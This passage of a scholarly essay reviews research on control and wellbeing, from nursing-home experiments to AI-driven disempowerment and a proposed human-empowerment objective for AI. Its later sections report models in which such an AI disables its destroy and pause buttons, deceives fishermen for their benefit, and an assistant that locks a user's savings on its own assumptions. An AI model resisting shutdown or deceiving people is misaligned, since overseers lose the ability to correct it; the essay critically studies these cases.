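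Even if Conly is right about cigarettes, her argument gives little support to the managers of the estate. A parliament's laws bind its members too, and voters can elect a new parliament to repeal them. The residents can't remove the managers, who are exempt from their own rules. If the residents voted to ban cigarettes, they would have fewer options, but they would be using a power they now lack over the terms of their lives.

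### Control and health in nursing homes

The best-known evidence on whether control improves people's lives comes from a nursing home in Hamden, Connecticut. The psychologists Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin suspected that nursing home residents were frail partly because they had almost nothing to decide. *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (1976) describes their experiment on two floors of the home. On the fourth floor, the administrator told residents that they were responsible for themselves, let them choose which night to watch a film, and gave them each a plant to look after. On the second floor, the administrator stressed the staff's responsibility for the residents, and nurses watered their plants.

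Three weeks later, the fourth-floor residents reported being happier and more active. Nurses judged that 93% of them had improved, compared with 21% of those on the second floor. But the samples were small. There were 91 residents in all, and the World Database of Happiness's *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)* records only 45 respondents and a non-response rate of 51%.

A 1977 follow-up found that after eighteen months, 7 of the 47 fourth-floor residents had died (15%), compared with 13 of the 44 on the second floor (30%). Rodin and Langer at first reported a z-score of 3.14 for the difference. A z-score measures how far a result lies from what one would expect if the treatment had no effect, and a score that far from zero would occur by chance about once in 600 trials. In a correction published the following year, which Mike Hall quotes in *Hotels and houseplants*, they changed the score to 1.73,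 which would occur by chance about 8 times in 100, and called the result "only marginally significant".

Hall goes too far in concluding that there was no true effect on mortality. A study of 91 people is too small to rule out a halving of the death rate, which would be very important if it were real. Hall's more damaging criticism is that the researchers randomly assigned whole floors, not individual residents, to the two treatments. Any difference between the floors, such as better nurses or more sunlight on one of them, could therefore have produced the result. The figure of 8 in 100 doesn't account for this because it was calculated as if each resident had been randomly assigned separately.

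McKnight's, in *Did a crackpot give a keynote speech at last month's LeadingAge conference?*, reports further objections from the psychologist James Coyne. He suggested that residents with plants might do better because their health-related behaviour changes. For example, they get a little exercise from bending and reaching to water the plant. He also found that other scholars had cited the plant study 848 times and the correction only six times.

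Richard Schulz published a better-controlled experiment in 1976. He randomly assigned 40 residents of a retirement home to four groups of ten. Students visited three of the groups over about two months, and the fourth received no visits. Residents in the first group decided when the visitor came and how long the visit lasted. Those in the second had no say but knew the times in advance. Visitors to the third group arrived unannounced. Schulz matched the number and length of visits across the three visited groups.

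The residents who controlled the visits became healthier and more active than those whose visitors arrived unannounced, but the residents who only knew the times in advance did about as well. The benefit may have come from having something to look forward to and plan around, which a considerate manager could provide without giving up any power. With only ten people in each group, though, Schulz could easily have missed a modest extra benefit of control.

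The benefits did not last. In 1978, Schulz and Barbara Hanusa reported on the residents two to three and a half years after the visits ended. Those who had controlled or predicted their visits had declined sharply, while those who had received unannounced visits or none had stayed fairly stable. Losing the visitors cannot fully explain the decline, because the residents with unannounced visits lost theirs too. Schulz and Hanusa thought the residents' beliefs might explain why the results differed from those at the Connecticut home. Langer and Rodin had encouraged people to see themselves as responsible, whereas Schulz's residents owed their control to a research project that ended. If that explanation is right, the decline is a small example of the dependence on goodwill that Pettit warned about. But the groups were so small that a few unrelated illnesses could have produced the same result.

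*Effects of a Control-Relevant Intervention on Nursing Home Residents' Perceived Competence* later repeated part of the Connecticut study with two groups of 14 residents. One group heard a message about personal control and received real opportunities to exercise it, while the other heard that the home was committed to caring for them. Afterwards, the first group had higher self-esteem and felt more competent. This supports the idea that a little control can improve how residents see themselves, but it is not evidence that control helps them live longer.

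Residents in these studies chose film nights, tended plants and arranged visits, but they gained no new say over larger decisions such as whether they lived in the home, who ran it or what would happen when their money ran out. The results could therefore understate the value of strategic agency, if larger powers matter more, or overstate it, if people get most of the benefit from small daily choices and find the larger ones a burden.

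### Paying to keep a decision

Economists have tried to test whether people value control for its own sake. This is difficult because people usually expect to choose better for themselves than others would, so someone who insists on choosing may only want a better result.

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, dealt with the problem in two stages. In the first, one participant could choose a project and how much effort to put into it, or hand both decisions to a partner. More effort made success more likely but cost money. The participant had to state the lowest effort from the partner at which she would hand over both decisions. At exactly that level, keeping them and handing them over should have been equally attractive to her. Each option amounted to a lottery, with known chances of known payments to the two people.

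In the second stage, the experimenters offered each participant the same two lotteries, one from keeping the decision and one from handing it over, but with no decision attached. They asked what sure payment she would accept in place of each. If she had cared only about the payments, she would have given the same answer for both. On average, participants valued the lottery from handing over the decision 16.7% more. If the lottery from keeping control was worth 100, the other was worth 116.70, so people had been willing to give up about a seventh of the larger amount to keep the decision. But the decision also affected the partner's earnings, so some participants may have been paying for power over someone else.

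*The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014) involved no such power. Participants could bet on themselves or on a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. Many people overestimate their own ability, so the experimenters needed to know what each participant believed. Their 2012 working paper explains that participants looked at each question for 15 seconds and estimated the chance that they, or the partner, would get it right, before they knew they would be betting on the answers. Later they chose between bets that each paid $20 for a correct answer, while seeing their own estimates.

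Suppose a woman gave herself a 55% chance of success and her partner 60%. Betting on herself is worth $11 on average and betting on her partner $12, so by her own estimates she gives up $1 if she bets on herself. In the published results, participants would have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time if they had always followed their estimates, but they actually did so 64.9% of the time. The average participant was willing to give up 8% to 15% of expected earnings from the bets to bet on themselves.

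Most of these sacrifices were small. In the working paper, participants nearly always took the better bet when their two estimates differed by more than 20 percentage points. Under a cautious classification of the participants who behaved consistently, 18 paid to bet on themselves, six paid to avoid it, and 45 did neither. The experimenters also tested whether people avoided the partner's bet simply because they knew less about the partner, but giving them more information did not reduce the average amount they were willing to pay.

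Participants who bet on themselves wanted their payment to depend on their own performance, which is closer to wanting to achieve something than to wanting to choose. *Intrinsic Preferences for Choice Autonomy* (Freundt, Herz and Kopp, 2023) came closer to testing choice alone, in online experiments with 1,422 people. The experimenters used ten questions to adjust two lotteries until each participant was about equally happy with either. One lottery paid 600 points with a probability of 25% and 1,600 points otherwise. Someone who cared only about averages would be equally happy with an even chance of 600 or 2,100 points, since both lotteries average 1,350 points. The experimenters then asked each participant what they would pay to choose between the two lotteries themselves instead of having another person choose for them.

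This is the closest experimental equivalent of the guarantee, because participants expect to do equally well whoever decides. On average, they valued choosing at 5.2% of what the lotteries were worth to them. But 19.1% of participants would pay nothing to choose, and 27.1% would pay *not* to choose. When a coin toss replaced the other person, the average fell by half. This suggests that people value choosing partly because they dislike having someone else decide for them, as the respect argument would predict. But even though a coin cannot insult anyone, many people still paid to avoid the coin toss.

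A wish for control doesn't prove that control is good for the person who wants it. Owens and colleagues point out that money lost through overconfidence is plainly a loss, but that it is less clear how to regard money someone knowingly spends on control. A hedonist would care whether the spending made anyone happier, which these experiments don't show. We also can't apply percentages from bets of a few dollars to the choice of a home, a career or a spouse, because someone who would pay to have a coin toss pick her lottery might still be horrified to have these larger choices made that way.

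### Decisions people would rather not make

The decisions in these experiments were minor, but *Tragic Choices* (Botti, Orfali and Iyengar, 2009) concerns a decision so terrible that many people wished someone else would make it. The study analysed interviews with 19 parents, or couples, whose babies had died in intensive care after treatment was withdrawn or limited. The parents had made the decision in the nine American cases, while in the ten French cases the doctors had made it and taken the parents' consent for granted.

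The American parents seemed to suffer more. Several blamed themselves, and one mother said she felt she had "played a part in an execution". None of the French parents expressed guilt. *Autonomy Gone Awry*, an earlier study by Orfali and Gordon of a wider group of parents, also found that French parents were more satisfied with their babies' care and coped better with a child's death.

These comparisons can't isolate the effect of deciding, because the American hospitals changed medical teams more often, which gave parents less continuous support, and because the two countries differ in how much people trust doctors. Botti and colleagues therefore ran three experiments in which Cornell students imagined being the parents of a premature baby named Julie. In the first, with 177 students, some chose whether to withdraw treatment, while others read that the doctors had decided to withdraw it.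 On a scale of negative feelings from 1 to 9, students who chose withdrawal averaged 7.35, compared with 6.61 for those who read that the doctors had explained both options before deciding.

A third group read that the doctors had decided without mentioning any alternative. The group averaged 7.53, so they felt no better than those who had to choose. In this experiment, having doctors decide helped only when the doctors mentioned the alternative. This fits the interviews, in which parents in both countries wanted full information whoever made the decision.

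In another of the experiments, the doctors also said they thought the only thing to do was withdraw treatment. Students who then chose withdrawal felt no worse than those whose doctors decided (6.81 and 6.89). Without this advice, the students who chose felt worse (7.42 and 6.40). Botti and colleagues conclude that the pain of choosing comes from feeling that one has caused the outcome. If so, a doctor can relieve some of that pain by giving a clear recommendation and still leaving the decision to the person choosing.

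The students were also ambivalent. In the first experiment, those who chose gave an average rating of 1.60 out of 9 for how much they liked having to decide. But when asked how much they would rather have left the decision to the doctors, they averaged only 2.74. The students were imagining a tragedy, but some of the bereaved parents were just as torn. One French mother said she preferred doctors to decide, but also that they should not be the only ones to say when to stop.

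This evidence counts against the idea that more control always makes people feel better. It does not refute the respect argument, because a painful decision can still belong to the person who makes it. The case is also unusual because the parents were deciding about a baby's life as well as their own future, so the doctors were not simply overruling someone for her own good.

Although the decision was momentous, the study provides little evidence about strategic agency, because illness had fixed the parents' options, the decision was irreversible, and making it gave them no continuing power over anything. Neither hospital system, as the researchers describe it, let parents choose whether to decide, since American parents had to and French parents could not. A parent who may either decide or ask a trusted doctor to do so has more control than either group had and need not carry the whole burden.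 Botti and colleagues cite earlier research by Kahn and Baron in which people were willing to hand hypothetical treatment decisions to a doctor, and note that handing over a decision is itself a decision. None of their own experiments let students hand over the decision.

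## Benevolent AI systems more powerful than people

A sufficiently advanced AI system might come close to guaranteeing that people's welfare will never fall, which no estate manager could do for residents. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said that if computers ever got control, people would survive at their sufferance, and that if people were lucky, "they might decide to keep us as pets". Researchers who take this prospect seriously have mostly tried to ensure that a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people in nearly every domain, would be friendly. Sparrow (2023) argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that people would be unfree even if this effort succeeded.

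### Friendliness without a check

Sparrow relies on Pettit's view that uncontrolled power to interfere in someone's choices is domination, even if its holder never uses it. His argument has three steps:

1. A superintelligence would have the power to interfere in people's choices.
2. People could not check that power.
3. A superintelligence would therefore dominate people, however friendly it was.

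The second step matters most, because governments can also interfere in people's lives. In Sparrow's view, a government leaves its citizens free only if it is "hostage to reason". This means that it has to justify its actions in terms they accept, and that they must be able to stop it if they are not convinced, by overthrowing it as a last resort. A friendly AI might meet the first requirement by asking people what they want and carrying out their decisions, but it could not meet the second, because a superintelligence could presumably outwit any attempt to limit its power.

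For republicans, an AI's promise of kindness does not make people free, just as her husband's indulgence did not make Nora free in *A Doll's House*. Sparrow also considers a guarantee that the AI will never want to harm people. He admits that this case pushes republican intuitions to their limits, but he still thinks people would be unfree, because the AI could harm them if it wanted to. On Carter and Kramer's view, the AI's unused power would not make people less free, because the guarantee reduces the overall risk of interference to zero. Republicans are still troubled because the AI would be certain to succeed if it did try to interfere.

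Sparrow would be satisfied by an AI that *could not* act against human interests, presumably because its design prevented it from ever wanting to. He doubts that anyone could build one, or that it would count as a genuine agent. He also warns that it might have a mistaken idea of people's interests permanently built in.

Sparrow's standard seems inconsistent, however. He rejected the guarantee because the AI would succeed in harming people if it wanted to, and that may still be true of an AI that cannot want to. A more consistent republican would say that people are free only if they can stop the AI, whatever it wants. That standard is harder to meet, but it matches what Sparrow says about governments.

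He also predicts that people would pander to the AI, as pets do to their owners, and would struggle to make plans while worrying about how it might react. Those harms would largely disappear if people had a guarantee they trusted. If the AI also carried out their decisions about where to live, what work to do and which laws to have, they would have a good deal of strategic agency. They would be at its mercy, as Thomas Cromwell was at the king's, but unlike him they would never fall from favour. They would have much less strategic agency if the AI acted on its own view of what was good for them, even if that view was correct.

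### Optimal freedom

In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) explains why this dispute matters by comparing developing superintelligence to boarding a plane. Most people will fly despite a small risk of a crash, but nobody would board, whatever the odds, if the best possible outcome were a hijacking that everyone survived. Likewise, if life under a friendly superintelligence is bad, and it is the best we can hope for, we should not build one.

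Luck tests the argument by applying it to God, whom he takes to be all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good. God could interfere in anyone's choices, and nobody could overthrow God or face God as an equal. If a friendly AI would dominate us, so would God, and anyone who accepts Sparrow's reasoning should hope that God does not exist. Some people will accept that conclusion, but Luck is addressing those who would like God to exist, whether or not they believe in God.

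A perfectly good God cannot want to do wrong, but theists usually still regard God as an agent. Similarly, many people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and they are still agents. An AI that could not want to harm people might therefore be an agent too.

Luck accepts that a friendly superintelligence would dominate us, but questions whether we should want to be completely free. He imagines two futures in which people use AI to make themselves rich, become corrupt, and decide to attack any alien civilisation that might threaten their luxury. In the first, the AI cannot act against human interests, and humanity destroys or enslaves all other sentient life. In the second, the AI can, and it stops the attack. The second future is clearly better. Luck concludes that we should want *optimal* freedom, the most freedom we can have under a power that interferes only when it is right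 to do so.

His more ordinary example comes from the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should dominate their children as little as possible but cannot avoid it entirely. Taking away all of a parent's uncontrolled power would deprive children of things that matter more to them, including intimacy and adequate care.

Neither example shows that adults should accept a ruler over their own lives. The aliens benefit from the AI's power in the second future, but that does not mean the AI should also decide where people live or whom they marry. People could also have ordered the AI in advance to prevent unprovoked attacks, like the drinker who gives a friend the key to his cabinet. Luck could reply that corrupt people would cancel the order, so the aliens are safe only if nobody can cancel it. That is a good reason to limit what humanity can do to others. The case of parents is less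 helpful, because children lack adult judgement and eventually grow up. Luck acknowledges this difference and uses the example only to show that domination is sometimes permissible.

Luck's argument depends on the claim that domination is acceptable when the dominator would interfere only for the right reasons. To welcome an actual superintelligence, he would also need to show that it would meet this condition, and he says he is not particularly confident that it would. Sparrow has to show both that a friendly AI would dominate us and that the loss of freedom would outweigh the benefits, which could be enormous. If the AI prevented 30 million deaths a year, many people would willingly give up some freedom. Sparrow allows that people should perhaps agree to become an AI's pets in some circumstances, so he and Luck disagree less about the principle than about how much freedom is worth.

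### Prosperity without influence

People could also lose their influence without any single AI system ruling them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) starts from the observation that economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well, and gives two reasons for this. People deliberately steer them, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. All three also depend on people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. A government that depends on skilled workers has a reason to educate them, even if nobody in it cares about education. Kulveit and colleagues call this second influence implicit alignment, and think it is easy to overlook because it has always been present.

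AI could weaken both kinds of influence. If AI systems do most work better and more cheaply than people, companies that insist on human workers and managers will tend to lose to companies that don't. Wages then shrink, and states get more of their revenue from taxing AI profits. Some oil-rich states already depend much less on taxing their citizens, and can use their revenue to keep the elite and the army loyal. Automated police and soldiers would remove another check, since people can refuse an order to fire on a crowd. Companies that profit from these changes can also spend the money to influence politics and public opinion. The private estate's switch to forestry, which needed far fewer workers, was a small example of the same process.

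State payments could keep everyone comfortable, but they would not restore this influence. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a state gains power over its citizens when it supports them and no longer needs their taxes. They describe this as shifting the burden, because people who once had some economic power of their own now have to rely on the state's continued goodwill.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish absolute from relative disempowerment. In *absolute* disempowerment, people struggle to meet even their basic needs, perhaps because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. In *relative* disempowerment, people stay wealthy or become wealthier but steadily lose influence over what happens. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy. Suppose the economy grew from 100 units to 10,000, and consumer spending grew from 70 units to 140. People would be twice as rich, but their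 spending would be only 1.4% of the total. Kulveit and colleagues compare relative disempowerment to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which have better tools and wider audiences for their art than ever before but are marginal in the countries around them.

A smaller share doesn't always mean less power. Someone whose income doubles can do more than before, even if others grow richer faster. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales similarly argues that even if AI systems actively seize power, it takes a further argument to show that people would lose theirs. Shares matter most when people and AI systems compete for the same thing, such as a plot of land or influence over a law.

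*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how people might gradually lose political power. Institutions come to treat human judgement as slow and expensive, so they bypass it. People then get less practice at making decisions, and eventually lack the expertise to challenge the ones that AI systems make. They keep their votes and formal authority but have little power. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which defends a proposal for AI-run corporations, is more optimistic. It answers worries about disempowerment partly by saying that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

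People could keep the legal right to vote for a ban on some use of AI, but that right would be only a nominal freedom if officials could no longer enforce the ban, or if voters could not find out what the systems were doing. So even if elections continue, whether people keep real political power depends on how well they can still understand what they are deciding and enforce it.

### Resistance, ownership and recovery

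Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes gradual scenarios for leaving out conflict. In these scenarios, each change makes the next one worse, and society moves towards catastrophe without serious opposition. But people react to what they expect, as when depositors who believe a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Jedlička therefore thinks that the expectation of powerful AI could cause social upheaval before the technology arrives.

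Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance but expect it to weaken as people become less necessary. The Pullman workers could shut down the company's shops because the company needed their labor, and they would have had much less leverage if machines had been able to build the carriages. If people's leverage is greatest before AI replaces them, then the early conflict that Jedlička predicts would come when resistance has the best chance of working, though it could still fail.

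Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, doubts that humanity as a whole would lose power unless AI systems had goals that differed from what people want (misalignment). If AI did all the work, he argues, income would go to the owners of capital, who are people. Even if AI systems earned wages, governments could tax them at more than 50% and give the money to people. He adds that the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them if they were losing control, and strong reasons to cooperate to keep it. Davidson guesses that scenarios in which everyone loses power despite well-aligned AI are about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

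His argument is much stronger for that small group than for everyone else, and he agrees that most people could lose their influence. Owning something also doesn't guarantee control over it. The British tax authority still collects money in the king's name, though the king does not decide how to spend it. (British kings lost much of their power through war and revolution, however, so their history is only partly an example of power slipping away quietly.)

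Davidson also tries to construct the strongest version of the scenario he criticises. Hundreds of companies compete to sell AI products, and the firms and people who hand over the most control get ahead. They justify this by coming to believe that AI systems may use resources for their own purposes. A cautious minority remains doubtful and keeps its investments, but its share of the economy shrinks. This version requires AI systems to be somewhat misaligned, but not to seek power. Davidson found it more convincing than he had expected.

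He thinks that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could even be a good thing, since people are often selfish and incompetent. That may be true of the results, but people can delegate decisions with or without keeping the power to take them back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines permanent disempowerment as the loss of both humanity's meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation and any realistic means of restoring it, even if humanity survives and prospers. Delegation alone does not meet this definition. A country whose AI systems draft every law could still govern itself if its legislators could understand and reject the drafts, and if enough people still knew how to write laws without help.

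### One person's agency and a society's

In a comment on *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* (GideonF, 2025), David Manheim objected that talk of disempowerment implies people will lose some control they have now but doesn't define that control. It is hard to define partly because it might belong to one person or to a whole society.

A society has something like an individual's strategic agency if its members can together set and revise the rules they live under. People can have a lot of power over their own lives but little of this collective power, or the reverse. A wealthy woman in a country run by AI systems might be able to choose her home, career and husband, even though the country's voters together could not change a tax. In a strict commune, the members' assembly might control everything, including each member's job and bedroom.

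People can easily lose collective power without noticing. In a country of 50 million voters, one person's vote has only a tiny chance of deciding an election. If elections stopped affecting what the government did, each voter's own influence would barely fall, but the 50 million together would have lost the power to replace their government. Someone who looked only at individual lives might conclude that little had changed.

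The loss can also begin with individuals. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI assistants, calls a person situationally disempowered when, for example, she acts against her own values in a particular case. She might ask an assistant to help write a public comment on an environmental rule, and it might subtly pressure her into a view she would not otherwise hold. She could still submit comments that reflect her values, but this one would not. If this happened to a million people, a government that faithfully followed public opinion would be acting partly on views that came from the assistant.

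### Human power as an AI system's objective

Some researchers have suggested that AI systems should aim to increase people's power, instead of trying to make them happy or guess what they want. In 2005, the computer scientist Alexander Klyubin and colleagues proposed an early measure of power called "empowerment", the channel capacity between an agent's actions and the resulting states of the world. Roughly, this is how much information the agent can send into the world by choosing what to do. Someone with eight buttons that each open a different door has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment. If all eight buttons open the same door, she has 0 bits, because her choice doesn't affect which door opens.

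Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that this measure has no clear connection to people's goals and ignores their mistakes. Their alternative, which draws on Sen's capability approach, starts from the goals a person *might* have. The AI needs a model of how she would behave under each possible goal, but it does not need to know which goals she actually has.

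Suppose the possible goals are to live in each of eight towns. For each town, the attainment capability C is a number from 0 to 1. It is the probability that she would get there if that were her goal, with a discount for delay. If each step of delay multiplies C by 0.99, a town she is certain to reach in ten steps has a C of 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. Her individual power is then

I = log₂(the sum of C^ζ over all her possible goals).

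The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1, so that reliable options count for more than a collection of long shots. Heitzig and Potham recommend a value of 2. Leaving delays aside, a woman who could be certain of living in any of the eight towns has

log₂(8 × 1²) = 3 bits.

Another woman is certain of staying where she is but has only a 10% chance of reaching each of the other seven towns if she wants to. She has

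log₂(1² + 7 × 0.1²) = log₂ 1.07 ≈ 0.1 bits.

If both women want to stay where they are, they might report equal satisfaction in a survey, but their scores on the measure still differ. Unlike a score on Barry's measure of success, the second woman's score also can't rise merely because she learns to love her town, since the measure already counts all the goals she might have.

One reason to set ζ to 2 is that it makes the scale symmetrical. The woman has 3 bits of power when the choice of town is entirely hers. If a lottery assigned her to a town regardless of her wishes, C would be 1/8 for each town, and her power would be log₂(8 × 1/64) = −3 bits.

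The measure also allows for people who find long menus confusing. Suppose a woman picks the option she wants 53% of the time from a menu of 19, but only 17% of the time from a menu of 100. In Heitzig and Potham's model, both figures correspond to the same level of error, at which about 19 options is best. She has about 2.4 bits of power with 19 options and 1.5 with 100. Klyubin's measure would give her 6.6 bits with the longer menu, because it doesn't account for her mistakes.

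Heitzig and Potham combine different people's power with a formula that gives extra weight to those who have least. At one setting, two people with 3 bits of power each have a combined score of 2, while one person with 6 bits and another with none score about 0. An AI that followed the formula would therefore usually try to spread power evenly. The paper's results come from proofs and simulations of very simple situations. In these, such an AI would sometimes ask for confirmation before acting, and would make binding commitments so that people could plan around them.

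### Whether the measure detects dependence

C depends partly on the AI's behaviour. Suppose one woman has her own car and can afford to live in any of the eight towns. Another has neither a car nor money, but an AI system always takes her wherever she asks and pays her rent. Each can be certain of living in whichever town she chooses, so each has 3 bits of power. If the AI stopped helping, the second woman could only stay where she was, and her power would fall to log₂ 1 = 0 bits. The basic measure doesn't capture this difference because it is calculated only from what the AI will in fact do.

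C is better at detecting dependence on other *people*, because it averages their behaviour over all the goals they might have. If the woman can leave the estate only with a human manager's permission, and half of the manager's possible goals would lead him to refuse, her C for leaving is 0.5. If an AI with a fixed policy of always agreeing took the manager's place, her C would be 1. On Pettit's view, her C should be lower under the AI, because a superintelligence would be much harder to resist than a manager.

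As a partial remedy, Heitzig and Potham suggest making the AI assume that it might stop working, or even start trying to minimise human power. It would then have a reason to give the second woman a car of her own. But the strength of that reason depends on how likely the AI thinks it is to fail. If it thinks there is a 1% chance that it will break down before she moves, her C for each of the other seven towns falls to 0.99, and her power falls only from 3 bits to about 2.97. The remedy treats dependence as a risk, much as Carter and Kramer treat the power of a kindly master. A republican would also want to know how much power she would have if the AI were hostile, however unlikely that is.

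Another problem is that the score depends on which goals are listed. A person who can choose among eight carpet colours scores 3 bits, the same as one who can choose among eight towns, although only the choice of town is strategic. If the goals are compatible with one another, the measure can also count benefits that involve no choice. Suppose the list consists of being fed, warm, healthy and five other comforts, and the estate's managers provide all eight whatever the resident does. Each goal has a C of 1, so she scores 3 bits. This problem does not arise if the goals are mutually exclusive, like living in different towns. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a badly chosen list can distort the results, and they discuss a version that builds the list automatically from the possible states of the world.

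Their main formula also adds up only individual power, so it could give a high score to a society whose members can choose their own towns and careers but cannot act together to change its laws. They mention in a footnote that the same method could measure the power of groups.

### False beliefs and the pause button

An AI that tries to increase people's power might deceive them. For example, ten fishermen might share a lake, and each would catch less if he believed the others were doing the same. The AI could falsely tell each man that the other nine had already cut back. The fish would recover and all ten would have more options in later years, but they would have made their decisions because of a lie. Heitzig and Potham accept that their AI might mislead people about one another's behaviour in such situations. They suggest penalising the AI when people's beliefs about how others will act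 differ from its own model.

The AI might also gain more power than it gives people. Even if it shares all the results of its scientific research, only the AI may be able to understand some of them. Heitzig and Potham think it is debatable whether this matters as long as people's power grows too. For Sparrow it would matter a great deal, because a wider gap in power would make the AI harder to check.

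The most worrying result is that the AI can choose to stop people from switching it off. In one model, the AI can enable or disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. For most settings of the model, it disables the destroy button because being destroyed would permanently end the help it gives. It usually leaves the pause button enabled, but disables it if people are too likely to press it or rely too heavily on the AI's help.

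In one simulation, a person has 100 bits of power with the AI's help and 90 without it. Being able to pause the AI adds 1 bit, but she loses 10 bits while it is paused. The AI leaves the pause button working only if the chance that she will press it at any given moment is below about 1 in 11. If its help added 20 bits instead of 10, the limit would be roughly 1 in 20. So the more she depends on the AI, the more reason it has to stop her from pausing it.

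Heitzig and Potham say it is unclear whether resisting a pause is undesirable, since the AI does so only when this increases human power by their measure. But a person who presses the pause button has made a decision, and the AI overrules it to preserve her ability to make other decisions. Groll would say that the AI treats her will as one consideration to weigh against others, when her decision should have settled the matter. One way to prevent this is to make a working pause button a fixed requirement, which the AI may not trade for any gain in measured human power.

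## How to judge whether a helpful AI system preserves its user's agency

Today's AI assistants have far less power than a superintelligence, and a user can normally close one whenever she likes. But she may lose power over her life without ever wanting to pause the assistant if it manages her savings, answers her letters and decides which job advertisements she sees. This loss is hard to notice because the assistant may show every ordinary sign of being a good one.

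User satisfaction is not a reliable measure of agency, because a satisfied user may have learned to expect little say, or may not yet have seen the consequences of advice she liked. Task success is not reliable either. *Combodied Agents* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI can improve a document but leave its author with less understanding. Good outcomes are also insufficient evidence of agency, since the resident of the estate has them.

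Measuring how much the user takes part seems more promising. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), a study of 250,000 conversations, uses a five-level scale, from tasks the AI handles alone to tasks it cannot do without continuous human involvement. But a user may be heavily involved only because she is carrying out the assistant's instructions, and a user who hands over her tax return may still be able to take it back. Giving the user the final say is not enough either. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) notes that choosing whether to use something an AI has produced does not by itself give a user control over what it does. A tenant might approve a letter to her landlord without noticing that it gives up her right to renew the lease.

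### Two frameworks

*Who's in Charge?* cites the philosopher Carina Prunkl, who distinguishes two kinds of autonomy that AI could threaten. Autonomy as authenticity, which Frankfurt and Christman tried to define, is pursuing goals that are truly one's own. Autonomy as agency is the capacity to pursue goals and influence the world, and it covers much of strategic agency.

Threats to authenticity and threats to agency need different remedies. A video site that shows a teenager the same narrow ideal of beauty every day may change what she wants, and rules about the site's design might help. Police who use face recognition to identify protesters make it dangerous for them to act on their wishes, without changing those wishes. Redesigning the software would do little about that danger, so the law has to limit how police use it.

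London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, use the capability approach to say when an AI system really benefits someone. They start from the lives a person could lead, given her resources, her abilities and the society around her. Suppose a woman cares about her career and her family, and rates three possible jobs on both:

| | Career | Family |
|---|---|---|
| **Job abroad** | 9 | 3 |
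| **Local job** | 5 | 8 |
| **Night shifts** | 4 | 3 |

The job abroad and the local job are both "maximal", because no other option is at least as good in both respects and better in one. Night shifts are not maximal, because the local job is better in both respects. London and Heidari do not add up the scores, because they doubt that everything in a life can be measured on a single scale.

They then set two conditions for an acceptable AI system. It must leave the person at least one way of living above a basic minimum in matters such as health and control over her environment. For every maximal life that was open to her before, it must also leave her one that is at least as good in every respect by her own considered values. An assistant that filters out the night shifts does no harm by this standard. One that hides the local job breaks the second condition, even if she would have chosen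 to go abroad.

A system that meets these conditions avoids wronging its user but does not necessarily benefit her. A smart speaker that lets her play music without finding her phone adds an option, but London and Heidari call this a weak benefit because it may contribute nothing to the life she wants. An assistant that finds her a local job rated 6 for career and 8 for family provides a meaningful benefit.

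The framework also helps identify what went wrong when an assistant fails someone. If the assistant hides the local job because the overseas employer pays the assistant's developer a commission, the developer is deceiving and exploiting her. If it hides the job because the developer thinks young people ought to travel, the developer is using deception as a means of paternalism.

London and Heidari say that their model describes a person's options at the time she uses the system, not over her whole life, so it has difficulty with dependence. If a woman could take the local job only as long as an assistant handled all her paperwork, the job would still count among her options. They do recognise that relying on a system for something important makes its faults more dangerous. One way to extend their model would be to list her options twice, with and without the assistant.

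### Two assistants with equal results

Ana and Beth each let an AI assistant manage their money, health and job search. After a year, each has saved £6,000, lowered her blood pressure to a healthy level and found the same sort of job, paying £40,000.

Ana's assistant began by asking what she wanted. When she said she might retrain as a nurse, it suggested a savings account she could empty at any time. It taught her to read her blood pressure results and told her which jobs it had ruled out and why. She has all her passwords and records.

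Beth's assistant assumed that she wanted the highest salary. It locked her savings away for five years, told her what to eat and when to take her tablets, and showed her only the job offer it ranked first. Beth signed what it gave her. She didn't know where her savings were or what her tablets did.

By most measures their *welfare* is equal. It may be higher for Beth, because Ana spends three hours a week discussing options, while Beth spends that time with friends. A hedonist who found Beth happier would say that Beth had the better assistant. On an objective-list theory that includes achievement or understanding, Ana gains something that Beth lacks, but a defender of the theory would have to decide whether that is worth more than the time with friends.

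Asking about aims matters mainly for *autonomy*. Nobody has tampered with Beth's values, so Christman would still call her autonomous, but her assistant is not acting on those values. If she would rather have earned less and lived near her mother, an important part of her life now follows from a false assumption. She could also lose autonomy in Christman's sense, because a year of salary comparisons might make her care more about money, and she might want to repudiate that change if she saw how it came about.

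Showing users alternatives affects both their autonomy and their strategic agency. Ana can compare her job with the others and decide whether it fits her values. She also knows what else she could do if the job goes badly, whereas Beth may not realise she has other options.

The remaining differences concern *strategic agency*. If both women decide next year to train as nurses, Ana can use her £6,000 for the fees, but Beth has to wait another four years for hers. If both assistants triple in price, Ana can leave over a weekend, while Beth might need months to work out what her assistant has been doing. Pettit would add that the company running Beth's assistant has power over her even if it never raises the price.

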